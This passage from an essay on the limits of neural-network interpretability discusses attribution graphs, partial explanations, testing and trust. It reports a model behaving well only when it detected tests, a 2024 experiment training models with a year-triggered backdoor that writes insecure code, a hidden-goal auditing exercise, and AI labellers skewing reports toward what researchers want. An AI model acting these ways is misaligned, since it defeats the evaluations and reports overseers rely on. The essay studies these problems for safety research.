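5. They changed some of these groups in the original model to see whether its output changed as expected.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a substitute model with 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin", so the model was not relying only on a memorised answer. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones instead, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found signs of a shortcut that worked alongside the two steps.

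Another prompt asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model wrote any of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line, which ended in "habit". The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they tried.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose those prompts themselves, and they say that even their successes cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the figure is not the share of the model they explained. They also judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, and people often overrate their understanding of a mechanism. The interventions are better evidence, because the model could have answered something other than "Sacramento".

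In a small test model, the substitute chose the same next word as the original for 50 per cent of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had left out the easiest predictions, so the figure for ordinary text would probably be higher. Adding the corrections from step 2 makes the outputs match exactly, but the corrections have no interpretation. Discarding the minor features typically loses another 20 per cent of the behaviour explained, and can still leave hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.

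The work is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues say that the overall picture in a diagram usually becomes clear after an hour or two, not counting follow-up experiments. Each diagram explains only one word or piece of a word. At that rate, one person working full-time would need at least three months to explain a 500-word answer.

### What researchers still cannot explain

Ameisen and colleagues' method shows what information the attention layers move, but not why they move it from one word rather than another. A 2026 tool on the website Neuronpedia explains part of this by showing which features make the model attend to a particular word. It works on Qwen3-1.7B, a model with about 1.7 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

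Other researchers have trained models to be easier to explain. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) describes networks in which most weights are zero, so each unit has few connections. In 2022, researchers explained how an ordinary model completes sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. The circuit they found had more than two dozen attention components with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all. Gao reports that the new networks perform tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about six channels and units. Explaining these new networks does not explain the models people already use, though Gao guesses that researchers could extend the technique to existing models.

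Barez and colleagues, whose review covers work up to mid-2026, say that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain. They cite no study for this figure, and it applies only to behaviours for which someone has found a circuit. They also list a good deal that remains unexplained:

- Most methods explain how a model chooses one word. Researchers still struggle to summarise a computation that unfolds over a long answer.
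- Many recent models contain hundreds of smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few for each word. Changing an activation can change which experts the model uses later, which makes the effect of the change hard to interpret.
- Finding the mechanism behind a behaviour does not guarantee that anyone can control the behaviour, and an intervention that works on one model may fail on another.
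- If researchers find no sign of deception in a substitute network, the original model may still contain some.

Barez and colleagues regard the main limitations of current methods as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. That seems right for most of these limitations, though some circuit searches are intractable in the worst case.

One strict test of an explanation is to replace a model's activations with the ones the explanation predicts and see whether the model still works as well. Gao says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have thought of. Researchers therefore measure progress with weaker tests, and a good score on those can still leave much of the computation unexplained.

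### A theory of training

Some researchers expect a more general kind of explanation. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, admit that current understanding is "primitive" but argue that a theory of how networks learn is beginning to emerge. They point to five kinds of progress:

- Mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly.
- Other networks become easier to analyse if one imagines them infinitely wide or deep.
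- Simple laws describe some overall results of training, such as how a model's error falls as the model grows.
- Researchers increasingly understand the settings that engineers choose before training, such as how much to change the weights at each step.
- Different networks often develop similar behaviour and similar internal representations.

Suppose that making a model ten times larger removes a fifth of its avoidable error. Under a scaling law of the usual form, making it ten times larger again removes a fifth of what is left. An engineer can therefore estimate how well a large model will perform from results on small ones, without knowing how any of them work.

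Simon and colleagues say that a theory of neural networks is hard to develop because networks are complex, not because they are opaque, since researchers can measure every weight at every stage of training. They want a theory that predicts averages and other broad properties of networks, as physics can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They expect mechanistic interpretability to be more like biology, which studies how particular organisms work.

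The theory could help explain why training produces one method and not another, a question the addition network left open. But a theory of averages would not necessarily explain why a particular model obeyed a particular dangerous request, just as the gas laws do not give the position of any molecule. The progress so far makes some theory of this kind likely. It is weaker evidence for the single account of training, representations and weights that Simon and colleagues hope for, because their most exact results concern simplified networks.

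### Settling for part of the explanation

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a different response to slow progress. Neel Nanda, who led the study of the network that adds modulo 113, now runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The team has stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and instead looks for partial explanations that solve particular problems.

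Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the team's reasons for its pragmatic approach. More ambitious work had disappointed them. Substitutes made of readable features kept leaving large errors, and networks often compensate when researchers remove a part. The behaviours that matter most now involve long chains of reasoning and using other software, which existing techniques handle badly.

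Their main example comes from Anthropic. In tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become much better at detecting tests, and it behaved well when it detected one. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on a pair of contrasting prompts and used the difference as a rough measure of this awareness. When they subtracted that difference from the activations while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The researchers did not need to know how the model detected tests or how it chose its answers.

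The example is persuasive, but the 8 per cent figure should be read with some caution. Google DeepMind notes that it is hard to verify that an intervention like this removes only the awareness of being tested. Subtracting a pattern of activations might also make the model behave worse by disturbing it in other ways.

Google DeepMind wants researchers to judge explanations by what people can do with them. In one exercise, a team trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. Practical tests like this are a better check than asking researchers whether they feel they understand the model. They can also show that an attractive idea is wrong. For example, Nanda's team expected classifiers built from readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not.

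Gao replies that people who do not know why a method works cannot tell when it will stop working. Someone who fixes a program by changing settings at random may see it break again after the next update. With deeper understanding, people might at least have some warning. A commenter on Gao's post objects that full human understanding is impossible, because AI systems contain too much detail about the world for anyone to hold in mind. Even answering one question perfectly would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that could change the answer.

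The objection works only against a demand that an explanation include every detail. Researchers on both sides could accept the goal of answering a particular question to a stated precision, though they would still disagree about which research is most likely to reach it.

Whether partial knowledge is enough depends on what it leaves out. Introducing a July 2025 interview with Nanda, Rob Wiblin suggested that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time could help people "muddle through" if they also used other safeguards. A monitor with that coverage could miss nearly a fifth of the concepts in use. Random misses might not matter, since a dangerous plan would probably show up sooner or later, but consistently missing the same dangerous concept would be a serious problem. A model's written reasoning is not a dependable substitute for looking inside the model, because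 it can sound plausible without matching what the model computed.

### Trusting what nobody can explain

People rely on many things whose workings they do not know, including pocket calculators. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Durán and Formanek argued that this can be reasonable even for a computer simulation whose steps nobody can follow in full. They held that people are justified in believing a simulation's results if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the program against its design and against measurements, seeing whether different models agree, the record of similar simulations, and experts' judgement.

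The philosopher Alex John London made a similar case for medical AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors gave people aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. They had good reason to, because they could see that it worked.

A plausible mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which can cause sudden death. In a large trial of two such drugs, 63 of the 755 patients given either drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 given a placebo. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, but the doctors' explanation left out whatever made the drugs dangerous. An incomplete explanation of a neural network could be wrong in the same way, so having one is not a reason to skip testing.

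Testing can give fairly precise assurance. If a system handles *n* randomly chosen cases without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 cases, that limit is 1 in 1,000. To get below 1 in a million, we would need 3 million cases, which may be too many if each test is expensive or a single failure would be a disaster.

The calculation also assumes that future cases will be like the tested ones. In the 1990s, researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals had sent people with both conditions straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the program to decide whom to send home would have taken away the care that kept the asthma patients' risk low. A neural network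 was more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients, partly because it might have learned the same rule without anyone noticing.

The problem is worse for a system whose behaviour depends on whether it is being tested. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code if the prompt said the year was 2023, and code with deliberate weaknesses if it said 2024. Such a model would have looked safe in any number of tests that gave the year as 2023. London's comparison with drugs is weak here, because aspirin works the same way whether or not a patient is in a trial.

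Defenders of reliability can fairly answer that good testers vary the conditions on purpose, and that people learn about mechanisms from past cases too. But testers can vary only the conditions they think of, and an explanation can suggest which ones matter. Anyone who knew that the pneumonia program treated asthma as a good sign could have predicted where it would fail without understanding the rest of the program.

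Partial knowledge was also useful with the 2024 models. Researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations whether it was about to write weak code. When they compared a random case in which the model was about to do so with a random case in which it was not, the classifier gave the first a higher score more than 99 per cent of the time. It did not explain how the model produced the code. However, the researchers already knew that the model contained a hidden behaviour, which nobody would know about an ordinary model.

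Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. Barez and colleagues therefore list proving that such an ability is absent among the tasks that most require understanding the mechanism. Current methods are not good enough for this. Lindsey and colleagues say their own methods would quite likely miss the computation that mattered, so finding nothing wrong should only slightly increase confidence that a model is safe.

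### The link between a model and the world

People also use neural networks to learn about other things, such as diseases. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that this kind of learning is usually limited by a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent, not by the model's complexity. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty.

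She compares two image classifiers. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors have long had independent evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, so the classifier can help them understand which moles are dangerous. The other guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its makers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the classifier might have relied on grooming or poses. Looking at the weights would not supply the missing evidence about hormones.

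Sullivan is right that a complete account of a model's computation could still leave us ignorant about the world. The pneumonia program is another example. Its rule about asthma was easy to read, but people had to know how hospitals treated asthma patients to see why the rule was misleading.

Still, evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer supports the classifier's judgement only if that judgement is based on the mole's appearance. In 2018, researchers working on such a classifier reported that it seemed more likely to call a mole cancerous if the photograph included a ruler. Doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them, so rulers were a useful clue in the training photographs. Finding this kind of mistake requires knowing something about how the model reaches its answers, but covering up the ruler and running the classifier again may reveal enough.

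Sullivan's argument also applies less well when people want to know about the model itself rather than use it to study something else. For example, whether a language model has a hidden goal depends on what the model does or would do, and evidence about the outside world cannot replace evidence about that.

### Explanations that people can check but not follow

Nobody could label 30 million features by hand, so researchers already use AI systems for much of this work. Barez and colleagues describe a common procedure in which one language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and proposes a label, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". A second model, given only the label, predicts how active the feature will be on new texts. If it predicts 8, 0 and 6 for three texts and the real activations are 9, 1 and 5, the label scores well.

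A good score does not establish what the feature does, because the feature might also respond to a rare phrase that appeared in none of the texts, or might have no effect on the model's answers. Barez and colleagues add that an AI system can repeat the same mistake across all the features it labels, and that its reports may include only favourable results or be skewed towards what the researchers seem to want.

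People can check some of these explanations without following them in full. If they chose 300 of the 30 million labels at random and found no mistakes, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 were wrong. Up to 300,000 labels could still be wrong, though, possibly including the few that matter most. Researchers can intervene to test more directly whether something causes a certain answer.

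The best case would be an explanation with a proof that a simple program can check, as with the four-colour theorem. People would not have to trust the AI system that found the proof, though they would still gain more knowledge than understanding.

An AI system might also produce an explanation that people can use but cannot fully check. Suppose it correctly predicts what a network will do after each of a thousand interventions, using an account too long for anyone to read. Engineers could use those predictions to repair the network, but the account would be another opaque system, and they would again have to find out whether it stayed accurate in new conditions. They would be better off if the system could also answer narrower questions in terms they understood, since they could test each answer separately.

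People need to understand the claim even when they cannot follow the proof. Anyone can understand the four-colour theorem's claim about maps without following its proof. A proof that a network will never send money without its owner's approval would be useful even to people who could not follow it, as long as they understood how "approval" was defined. They would learn very little from a proof that feature 8,112 never rises above 0.5 until someone found out what that feature represents.
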